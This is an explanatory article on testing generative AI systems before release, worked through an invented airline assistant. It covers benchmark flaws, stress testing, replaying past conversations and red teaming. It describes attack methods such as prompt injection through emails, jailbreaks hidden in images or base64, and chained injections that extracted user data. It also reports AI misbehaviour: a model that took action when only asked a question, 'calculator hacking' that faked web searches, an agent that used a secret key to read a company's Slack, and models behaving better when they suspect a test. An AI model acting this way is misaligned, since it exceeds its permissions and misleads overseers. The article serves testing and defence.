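# Testing Generative AI Systems Before Release: The Work and Its Cost

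## Why a benchmark score is not enough to release a system

Pre-release testing means finding out how a generative AI system will behave once customers use it. A generative system produces new text, images or actions in response to a request. Its core is a model, a network that has learned from large amounts of data to continue whatever input it receives. Companies usually add written instructions, filters, data sources and tools such as a booking database, and the system is the model together with these additions. Many of the test scores that developers publish are for the model alone, not the whole system that customers use.

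Suppose an airline wants to put an assistant on its website that answers questions about fares, changes bookings and pays refunds. The assistant would handle 400,000 conversations a month (the airline and its figures are invented). The model's supplier can show excellent scores on published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Those scores help the airline choose a supplier, but they don't cover most of what it needs to know before it releases the assistant.

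### How a generative system differs from ordinary software

The airline's existing booking form accepts a date, a route and a fare class. Testers can list the valid entries, the specification gives the right result for each, and an entry that works today will work tomorrow. Testers can't list every input to the assistant, because a customer can type anything, in any language, across twenty messages. No specification gives the right response to each input. The same question can also get a correct answer in the morning and a wrong one in the afternoon, because the model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates.

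No one can write down the correct behaviour for every conversation beforehand. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated airline customers. The airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings, and under the rubric (the written criteria for an acceptable output) the model was supposed to refuse them. Instead, it found a chain of permitted steps that got the customer the change anyway. The policy had presumably looked complete until a model found this gap. The scoring rule counted the model's solution as a failure, though Anthropic thought it was better for the user. A real airline that sells inflexible tickets cheaply might also consider it a failure. According to the passages of Anthropic's system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the behaviour went away once the policy stated that its purpose was to block every route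 to a change.

These properties also make a failure harder to interpret. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes attacks on Microsoft's own products to find their weaknesses, contrasts these failures with ordinary security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and rank by severity. When a model gives a harmful answer, testers may not know why it did or how often the same prompt would produce another. Without a detailed policy, they may not even agree that the answer was harmful.

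### How a benchmark produces a score

One public benchmark, τ-bench, comes close to the invented assistant's job. Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, released it in June 2024, and its airline part has 50 tasks. In each task, a second model plays the customer. The agent under test, a model with tools, receives the airline's rules and access to a database of bookings. If the customer wants a later flight, the agent has to look up the booking, check the fare rules and write the change to the database. A program then compares the database with the state it should be in, and the agent passes if the two match and fails otherwise. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues call this criterion rigorous and deterministic in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The score is the share of tasks passed. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 of the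 50, a score of 54.0%.

The database check is deterministic, but an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. These tasks contain requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and a proper refusal leaves the database unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. GPT-5, a leading model of August 2025, scored 30% in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. An agent that could not help any customer therefore scored higher than both.

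The answer keys also had faults. Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* counts 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems in grading or wording. According to Princeton's description of the 26-task version that omits them, some keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed its instructions would fail. Sierra made many corrections in later versions. A reader of the 2024 or 2025 scores could not detect these faults from the percentage.

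### What a sound score still leaves out

Even if every answer key is correct, someone has to think of a harm before writing a task for it. Safety benchmarks therefore measure what Bullwinkel and colleagues call "preexisting notions of harm", and can miss harms that a new capability makes possible. The τ-bench airline tasks cover bookings, cancellations, upgrades, loyalty points and itinerary changes. They don't cover a passenger asking whether she can fly a week after surgery, so a perfect score gives no information about how the assistant would answer her.

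The score also does not reflect where the system will be used. The same model can help a novelist with a plot or summarise patients' records for a hospital, and an invented detail that is harmless in the novel may injure a patient. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, point out that most generative benchmarks grade single questions and answers. They think the biggest weakness is that benchmarks do not capture how people interpret and act on the output. If the assistant wrongly promises a refund, the damage depends on whether the customer ignores the promise or cancels the whole trip because of it. The supplier's figures also leave out the airline's own instructions and filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the developer's published report on its tests of the model, gives results on disallowed content for the model without its system-level safeguards. This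 is a sensible way to examine the model, but it does not test the airline's product.

An average score also hides how serious the failures are. If the assistant handles 99% of conversations acceptably, its failure rate, the share of conversations that break a stated rule, is 1%, or 4,000 failures in a month of 400,000 conversations. With the same 99% score, the airline could tolerate the failures if they were all clumsy seat assignments, but not if one gave a passenger's address to a stalker.

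An average score also hides how consistently an agent passes each task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had the same 60% chance of passing each task, the result for eight runs would have been under 2% (0.6⁸). So it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, and the 60% average does not show which. Newer agents do better, but their results still vary between runs. The first entry in Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* has an accuracy of 83.1% and scores 0.77 for consistency of outcomes across repeated runs of a task, where 1 is perfect.

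### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark stops being informative when every new model does well on it. OpenAI had a test of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the system reads, such as an email, are meant to divert it from its user's task. On the version called Connectors, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, its successor GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 and GPT-5.5 reached 1.000. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, OpenAI dropped this test and a harder related one as saturated. But some attacks had still been succeeding before Astra, which raised resistance to injected instructions from 96.23% to 99.79% against OpenAI's newer automated attacker.

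OpenAI's standard tests for disallowed content also stopped distinguishing between models. The company replaced them with Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations representative of difficult examples from real use, chosen because existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The new set distinguishes between models again, but OpenAI warns that its error rates do not describe average traffic. The airline could not forecast its failures by multiplying such a rate by 400,000. Neither an easy test, which shows almost no failures, nor a deliberately hard one, which shows far too many, gives the failure rate to expect in ordinary use, which the airline needs to decide on a release.

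Coding benchmarks have also stopped being useful. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and asks for a fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024 with 500 problems, chosen from 1,699 candidates that were each reviewed by three experts. Developers then regularly quoted their scores on it when they released models. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

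Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six reviewers on each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set. In one, the hidden tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name failed. A model with no inside knowledge was therefore unlikely to score far above 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

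Models had already been trained on parts of the benchmark, because the bug reports and their fixes were public and developers train on public code. When OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning showed that it remembered the release notes containing the required parameter. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

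OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, less than five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

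Better benchmarks would fix some of these faults. OpenAI now wants tests that experienced developers write for the purpose, and private tasks with careful grading would deal with leaked answers and wrong answer keys. But the tasks would still be ones that somebody thought of in advance, they would still run outside the airline's product, and the results would still be reduced to an average.

### What benchmarks do well

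Benchmarks are still useful to the airline. If it has to choose among five models, a common set of tasks is the fairest way to compare them, and it can repeat the comparison whenever a supplier updates a model. Benchmarks can also rule out a model that cannot look up a booking before the airline pays people to converse with it. Fixed question sets are cheap to run, and shortening them makes them cheaper. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how researchers cut one exam-style benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with about 2% error. Agent benchmarks can be shortened by a factor of 3.5 at most, though a full run of the τ-bench airline tasks has cost between $0.31 and $180, depending on the agent.

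Another advantage of a fixed public test is that outsiders can check it. Zhu and colleagues could expose the silent agent because they had access to the tasks and the scoring code. But public material can also end up in training data.

Benchmarks can also include attacks discovered through more labor-intensive testing. In adversarial simulation, or red teaming, testers send a system what an attacker would send it, which takes far more human effort than running a benchmark. Once they find a new weakness, they can collect the successful attacks into a fixed set and run it on every later model. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra, using prompts from automated attackers told to produce jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker whose output was not used in training, to check that the model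 had learned more than a list of known tricks. A good result on such a set is useful, but OpenAI added a caveat to the system card a few days after release: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

### What the remaining work costs, and its order

Learning what a benchmark score doesn't show takes computing power, labour and calendar time, and it can delay the release. Developers need computing power to run the system under test and often a second model that attacks or grades it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on the automatic search for jailbreaks alone. Testing also needs people to read, judge and argue. The reviews behind SWE-bench Verified involved more than 5,000 individual readings before the benchmark was released, and the later audit added at least 828.

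Calendar time is harder to reduce by spending more money, because some steps have to wait for others. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). During those weeks, SecureBio reported a weakness, OpenAI supplied a changed version, and SecureBio tested again. While it waits, the company forgoes the system's benefits. On the assumed figures, each month of delay leaves the airline's human staff to handle 400,000 conversations.

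After using benchmarks to pick a model, the airline's team would first stress test the assistant by trying uses and conditions that nobody planned for, without assuming bad intent. It would then simulate attackers. For both, the team must decide how many conversations to run, since a rare failure shows up only in a large sample, and people must read the transcripts. Lawyers and subject experts judge which failures could lead to a legal claim or a scandal. Engineers fix the problems, testers rerun the failed tests and add new ones, and someone decides whether to repeat the process or release the assistant.

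## Stress testing for unexpected uses

The airline's testers could type odd questions into the assistant for weeks and still miss the most damaging failure, so they first have to choose what to look for. Microsoft's red team has published the scheme it uses to make this choice, based on more than 80 operations it carried out on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

### Choosing what to test

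Bullwinkel and colleagues break each test into five parts. The system is the model or product under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The technique is what that person does, described in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The weakness is the fault that lets things go wrong, and the impact is the resulting harm. In their example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's email, the actor is a scammer, and the technique is a prompt injection that makes the assistant display a malicious link. The weakness is that the model can't reliably tell its own instructions from the text it reads. If the user clicks the link, the impact may be stolen data.

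Microsoft's testers start from a possible impact and work back to the ways it could come about. They think this makes their findings more likely to matter outside the laboratory. To identify possible impacts, they ask what the system can do and where people will use it. Knowing what the system can do also lets them rule out some tests. For example, some large models can read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so a user can send them a harmful request in that form. If a small model can't read base64, testing that route is a waste of time.

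The actor can be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, and Microsoft's testers imitate these users too. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches such a user than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. The scheme still reflects its origins in computer security, though. It classifies the test for a chatbot user in emotional distress as "Defense Evasion", even though such a user isn't trying to evade anything.

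A more serious limit is that a team can work back only from impacts somebody has already thought of. Benchmarks have the same limit. The team can reduce this problem by having outsiders supply some of the behaviour, but it needs its own list to begin with.

### The airline's list

In this example, the airline's assistant can open any booking when a customer gives the reference and surname, and it can make changes and pay refunds without asking staff.

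Customers will use the system for more than the three planned purposes of fares, booking changes and refunds. They will ask whether they can fly at 35 weeks pregnant or need a visa for a stopover. Some will want help writing a complaint against the airline, and others will want company during a night at the airport. None of these uses is an attack. The table starts with four bad outcomes and describes an innocent customer who could cause each one.

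| Worst outcome | Customer who could set it off | Weakness to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger falls ill on board | A woman asks whether she can fly a week after surgery | The assistant gives medical clearance from general knowledge |
| A customer buys a ticket because of a refund that doesn't exist | A man asks about fares to his mother's funeral | The assistant invents a bereavement policy or quotes an old one |
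| A stalker learns where a passenger will land | A father asks whether his daughter's flight is on time | The assistant treats a reference and surname as permission to share an itinerary |
| A family loses its seats in the school holidays | A mother asks what she would get back if she cancelled | The assistant takes the question as an instruction |

Something similar to the last row has happened in a real system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some kinds of misbehaviour were significantly more common in GPT-5.5 than in its predecessor on coding work inside the company. One of these was taking action when the user was only asking a question. The airline's equivalent would be cancelling a booking when the customer had only asked a question.

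### Role play and repeated prompts

The most direct way to test a row of the table is to have a tester play the customer. Microsoft did this to see how a chatbot would treat people in distress. Over conversations of many messages, its testers played users including one who had lost a loved one and one who intended self-harm. The company is also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for such tests. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list the possible harms to the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues report how they ran the conversations but not how often the chatbot failed, so the case is useful only as a model for the method.

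For the funeral row, the airline could give a tester a short script. The tester plays a customer whose mother died this morning and who holds a non-refundable ticket for next week. The customer doesn't mention the death until his third message, and he loses his temper if the assistant asks for a certificate. The tester improvises the rest in response to the assistant. A single prepared question could miss an error, because the assistant may answer the fare question correctly and invent a bereavement policy only when the customer pleads.

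Role play by hand takes a lot of staff time, but a second model can do some of it. In its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI has a model play the user and respond to each of the assistant's replies. It grades every assistant message in these tests, whereas its standard tests grade only the last one. OpenAI deliberately makes the simulated users difficult, so the error rates, like those from its Production Benchmarks, are not forecasts of error rates in real use. Simulated users may also be more articulate than a real passenger typing on a phone while looking after a crying child. The airline would benefit from keeping some human role play for the worst outcomes on its list.

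Some failures show up only across many conversations. Microsoft tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that described people without giving their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. A single picture of a female secretary and a male boss doesn't establish bias, so the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand to see whether the generator kept assigning the same genders to the same roles.

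The method also works for text. A customer who writes "I missed my connection, what now?" doesn't say whose fault it was. The airline's testers could send that message 50 times and count how often the assistant assumes the passenger was late, without checking whether the first flight was late. One such reply might be dismissed as a slip, but 30 out of 50 would mean the airline was routinely refusing help it owes. Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT can write variations of the prompt, so the result need not depend on one wording. Fifty runs are enough to reveal a tendency this strong, but detecting a rare failure takes a far larger sample.

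### Letting other people use it

In all of these tests, the team decides what the customer wants. Early-access partners use the system for their own work before its release, including for purposes the team may not have thought of. OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 such partners before it released GPT-5.5. For the airline, the obvious partners are its own call-centre staff and some frequent flyers. But both groups know how airlines work, so they are unlikely to ask the confused questions of someone who flies once every five years.

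In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied public testing through 26 interviews and by taking part in three public events. They found that most exercises follow the same four steps. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results to fix the faults and test later models. According to Schwartz and colleagues, members of the public find things that expert testers don't anticipate, including "off-label" uses and failures in particular languages and cultures. At the airline's event, for example, someone with two surnames might discover that the assistant can't find her booking. The organisers have to give participants detailed instructions and define what counts as a failure.

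Singh and colleagues object that the public only gets to test systems after they are built. The airline's volunteers could report the surname problem, but by then they would have little say in whether the airline should replace its telephone line with an assistant. The airline also can't get a failure rate from a testing event, because volunteers looking for faults behave differently from passengers trying to get home.

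Field tests come closer to ordinary use. Schwartz and colleagues recommend having hundreds or thousands of people use the system for their own purposes in several sessions over days or weeks, while researchers record the conversations and ask participants what they did afterwards. These tests require random assignment and safeguards for human subjects. They are slow and expensive, and a developer could hardly repeat them in full for every round of attack and repair, which Microsoft calls a "break-fix" cycle.

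The follow-up questions matter because a transcript may not show whether an answer did any damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects field tests to reveal what content people actually saw, and wants to know how often it helped or harmed them, and whom. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which NIST tried this approach. Five organisations submitted seven applications, and the evaluation combined model testing, red teaming and field testing. Trained annotators judged the dialogues, and the testers filled in questionnaires about their experience. NIST (2025) concluded that both kinds of evidence can indicate how a system behaves. The two may well disagree, for instance when a customer is pleased with a refund promise that an annotator knows is false.

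The British government has run a long series of field tests on GOV.UK Chat, an assistant much like the airline's that answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that its answers were not accurate enough for an official site. The assistant invented information in a few cases, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users also dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A test without real users would probably have missed this. The airline should expect the same, since passengers have good reason to trust an airline's website about its fares.

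Two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat followed over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). On 26 March 2026 the developers made the assistant available in the government's app without announcing it, then spent seven weeks watching how people used it before the public launch in May (Government Digital Service, 2026). Development and trials took two and a half years in total, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the assistant after the launch and found it helpful for pointing people to information, but Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that its accuracy may still be limited.

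Few companies would spend that long, and the sample was still small by commercial standards. If each question counts as one conversation, the 26,000 questions equal about two days of the airline's assumed traffic.

### Replaying past conversations

A company that already runs an assistant has far more real behaviour stored in its logs. Deployment simulation makes use of it by replaying past conversations with the new model, to forecast how often the model will fail once released. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, in these steps:

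1. It took ChatGPT conversations that users had held with the previous model, GPT-5.5. It used only those of users who allow their data to be used for improving models, left out conversations that were not purely text, and sampled evenly from the rest.
2. It deleted the assistant's last reply in each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Everything before that reply stayed as it was.
3. Automatic graders labelled each new reply for disallowed content.
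4. The share of replies with a given label became the forecast for that kind of failure.

OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 model replies. Assuming five replies per conversation, the airline's 400,000 monthly conversations would contain 2 million replies, and the same rate would produce about 172 violations a month. The airline couldn't use OpenAI's rate, because people use ChatGPT for different things than they use the airline's system for, and the forecast covers the model without the filters around it. But it could do the same calculation with a rate from its own logs.

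OpenAI forecast about as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5, with statistically significant differences in two categories. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed answers on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged the increase in sexual content small enough to release the model.

OpenAI reports that its simulation had a median error of a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear as 12 or 8.3. OpenAI got this figure by having GPT-5.5 answer its own old conversations again and comparing the results with what it had done originally. The figure measures how faithfully the replay reproduces ordinary service, but the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol could be checked only after release.

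OpenAI had not been able to check its previous forecast either, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. Such changes can have a large effect. In April, OpenAI forecast harassment by GPT-5.5 in 56 per 100,000 turns, more than six times the July figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the July simulation found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the gap must therefore come from changes in OpenAI's measurement, and a reader who compared the two system cards would see an improvement that probably did not happen.

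### How good the forecasts are

The research behind the method provides better evidence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models. They forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools, and ran the same graders on real traffic after release. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results and the others retrospectively. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all these forecasts was a factor of 1.5, which is the figure to use when judging how far off a forecast for a new model might be.

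The researchers compared the method with two cheaper ones, one of which used the deliberately difficult prompts from OpenAI's system cards. For the 13 failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases and the difficult prompts in 7, little better than chance.

The second was to assume that the new model would fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay did not beat this assumption overall, although Williams and colleagues had predicted that it would. Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, so "no change" was a good guess. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay's estimate was closer in 8 of 11 cases. The replay is still worth running because a team doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, and it most needs to know about unexpected jumps.

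Stress testing can also find failures that nobody had listed. Before counting known failures, the researchers had an automatic auditor search the new replies for unfamiliar ones. In a retrospective test, the auditor would have caught "calculator hacking", a habit that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This is the only new misbehaviour of its kind that the researchers know of in that traffic, so the auditor has been tested on only one case.

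Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their test environment and the live service. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Models are also less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. This matters because models can behave better when they know they are being tested, which makes the results look too good. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test. It classed 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, so it could hardly distinguish between them.

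### Replaying a system that can act

The airline's assistant can issue refunds as well as write replies. If a replay let an untested model issue real refunds, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues faced this problem with coding agents, which edit files and send requests over a network. They used a second model to simulate the tools by inventing plausible results. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original conversation, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

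The airline would similarly need a copy of each booking as it stood on the day of the conversation and a simulated payment system that reports success or failure without moving money.

OpenAI later replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra to look for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. At this level of severity or above, Astra received 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. In one case, the user had only asked why some notifications arrived twice, but Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. A list of attacks would not have included the innocent request that led to this security breach.

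In the same replay, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra's advantage over Sol remained when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had shown such signs, but this filter misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. The realism achieved with earlier models may not hold for each new one, so testers have to measure it again.

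### What a replay can't show

The method requires past conversations and permission to use them. For their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues left out users who had not agreed, temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files. Such a forecast describes only the remaining users, and those who refuse may well be the ones who discuss the most sensitive matters. Removing personal details can also distort the results, and OpenAI suspects that it caused false alarms about fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 forecast. The problem could be worse for the airline, whose conversations are full of names, dates and booking references that the assistant must repeat correctly.

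The way people use a model also changes over time. Failure rates often varied more over the months a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions during that time. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent traffic. But recent traffic has gaps too. If the airline sampled conversations from a calm October, it would learn little about the week in January when snow closes its main airport.

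When an assistant gains a new ability, people use it in ways that don't appear in past conversations. Suppose the next version of the assistant accepts photographs, and passengers start sending pictures of medical certificates or of a rash. The logs contain no such messages, so replaying more of them would not help. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities. Role play and field tests have to cover the new feature until there are logs of people using it.

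Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At the airline's assumed 2 million replies a month, a failure just below that threshold would still happen almost ten times a month. If that failure gives a stalker a passenger's itinerary, the team has to test for it directly.

### Starting without past conversations

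When the airline first releases its assistant, it has no past conversations to replay, but it could use public ones instead. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent traffic. The replay also predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That could help the airline compare suppliers' models on general conduct such as harassment. It would help very little in judging how they handle refunds, because WildChat users presumably didn't ask a general chatbot to manage their airline bookings.

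The airline's records of written chats between customers and staff would be closer to real use, if it keeps them and its privacy terms allow testing with them. Testers could delete the staff member's last reply and have the assistant write a new one. The questions would be real, including the ones nobody planned for. But people write differently to a machine, and OpenAI's researchers did not test transcripts of this kind, so the airline should use them to find failures and treat any failure rate as a rough estimate.

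After that, it could follow GOV.UK Chat's example and quietly open the assistant to a few customers. One per cent of the assumed traffic would be 4,000 conversations in a month, which it could read and later replay when the supplier releases a new model. The assistant's failure rate would still be unknown, so during that month a member of staff should approve every refund and booking change before it takes effect.

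## Simulating attackers, by hand and by machine

The stress tests covered customers who mean no harm. In adversarial simulation, testers play people who would misuse the chat, for example to get a refund for a flight they have already taken or to find out where a former partner will land, and who try again after a refusal. This is also called red teaming, a term from the US military, which by the 1960s used "red teams" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*.

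### Choosing and equipping the testers

Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises with published accounts and found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at public events, and language models that attack other models. The choice of team affected what was tested. In a 2022 Anthropic exercise, crowdworkers had limited time, and some kept returning to one area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there. A crowd like this may never try an attack that takes longer to work out. Expert teams usually had fewer time limits and explored their chosen risks in more detail.

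Suppose the airline assigns four people for two weeks: a security engineer, a fraud investigator, a call-centre agent who has heard callers bluff their way past identity checks, and a native speaker of the airline's second language. At an assumed six hours a day and ten attempts an hour, they would make 2,400 attempts. The team includes the native speaker because a system may not behave equally well in every language. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English after safety training in English alone. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't know whether this holds for languages with less training text.

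The testers also need to see more than the chat window. If they see only what a customer sees, the test is realistic, but they lose time guessing why an attack failed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave outside testers a copy of the product that showed how its filters had classified each message. They could also read the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. Real attackers don't get this help, but after the release they have as much time as they want. The airline has only 240 hours of testing, so it should show its testers the assistant's instructions and the filter's decisions.

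Each tester needs a goal that someone else can check. A goal like "Make it misbehave" encourages people to pick easy targets, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. "Obtain the itinerary of a passenger whose booking reference you don't have" is harder, and others can easily tell whether the tester succeeded.

### What the testers try

Some researchers attack a model by using its internal numbers to calculate which changes to an input will push it towards a forbidden answer. Most commercial systems don't give outsiders the access this requires, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work just as well. They quote a saying from earlier research: "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". One model that accepted pictures usually refused requests for illegal content in text, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image.

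Attackers can also target the software around the model. In one operation, Microsoft's testers combined several handwritten prompt injections to make the system run code that extracted private user data. In another, they found an outdated video component through which a malicious file could have reached internal systems. That weakness had nothing to do with AI, and a team that tested only the model would have missed it. The airline's testers should attack the filters and the link to the booking database as well as the assistant.

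### Recording, reproducing and ranking the findings

A tester who talks the assistant into giving a refund has to be able to show how they did it. The record should contain the whole conversation, every use of a tool, and the versions of the model and its instructions. OpenAI asks outside testers to submit the full sequence of an attack so its engineers can reproduce it.

Engineers then have to run the attack more than once, because the model may respond differently each time. An attack that works on 3 of 20 tries is still a serious finding, since an attacker can repeat it. With a 15% chance on each try, an attacker who tries ten times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests account for this by giving the attacker a fixed number of attempts and passing the model only if it withstands all of them.

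OpenAI ranked jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra by assessing how much forbidden behaviour each one unlocked and then how much it impaired the model, because a jailbreak is less dangerous if it leaves the model unable to do the harmful task well. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned. A serious cyberattack can take hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker without a universal jailbreak might need a new jailbreak for each one.

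By the same reasoning, a trick that gets one tester a $20 voucher from the airline ranks low, while one that gives access to any booking ranks near the top, particularly if it needs no technical skill and can spread on a travel forum. Microsoft's red team stops after this ranking and leaves the repairs to the product team.

### How large the campaigns are

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two forms of one model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms for tasks that include adversarial testing. It also ran a public bug bounty on Fable 5, offering outsiders rewards for reporting flaws. The table lists the size of this bounty alongside other campaigns, using the figure from SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

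| Campaign | Disclosed size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 38,961 attacks | Anthropic published the attacks for others to use in testing |
| Public bug bounty on Fable 5, 2026 | About 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, and two that worked on specific tasks |
| Private testing firms on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Four firms, for more than a month from 3 June | OpenAI dealt with all their findings before release |
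| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Several rounds | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round |
| Private testing firms on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Four firms | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

These sizes are hard to compare. The bounty's figures work out at one attempt every 36 seconds, which few people could keep up by hand, so the participants presumably automated part of the work. A month of testing by four firms could involve four people or a hundred. Feffer and colleagues found that organisers usually disclosed costs such as hourly pay for crowdworkers but not for experts. OpenAI likewise doesn't disclose what it paid for the four firms' work on GPT-5.6. It gives the number of firms and their starting date, but not how many testers they used or how many hours those testers worked.

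The outside testing is also narrow. The four firms looked for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology, the same two fields OpenAI had chosen for targeted red teaming of GPT-5.5. The choice makes sense because a successful jailbreak in either field could do enormous harm. But the airline learns almost nothing about refund fraud from these tests, so it can't substitute its supplier's campaign for its own.

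### Handing the attack to a model

When Microsoft set up its red team in 2018, the team mainly attacked older kinds of machine-learning model. The company has since released far more AI products, many of which accept images and sound or take actions for the user. Each addition gives an attacker another way in. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that this growth made fully manual testing impractical, so the team began to automate part of it.

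An automated campaign runs in a loop. Suppose the goal is a refund on a non-refundable ticket:

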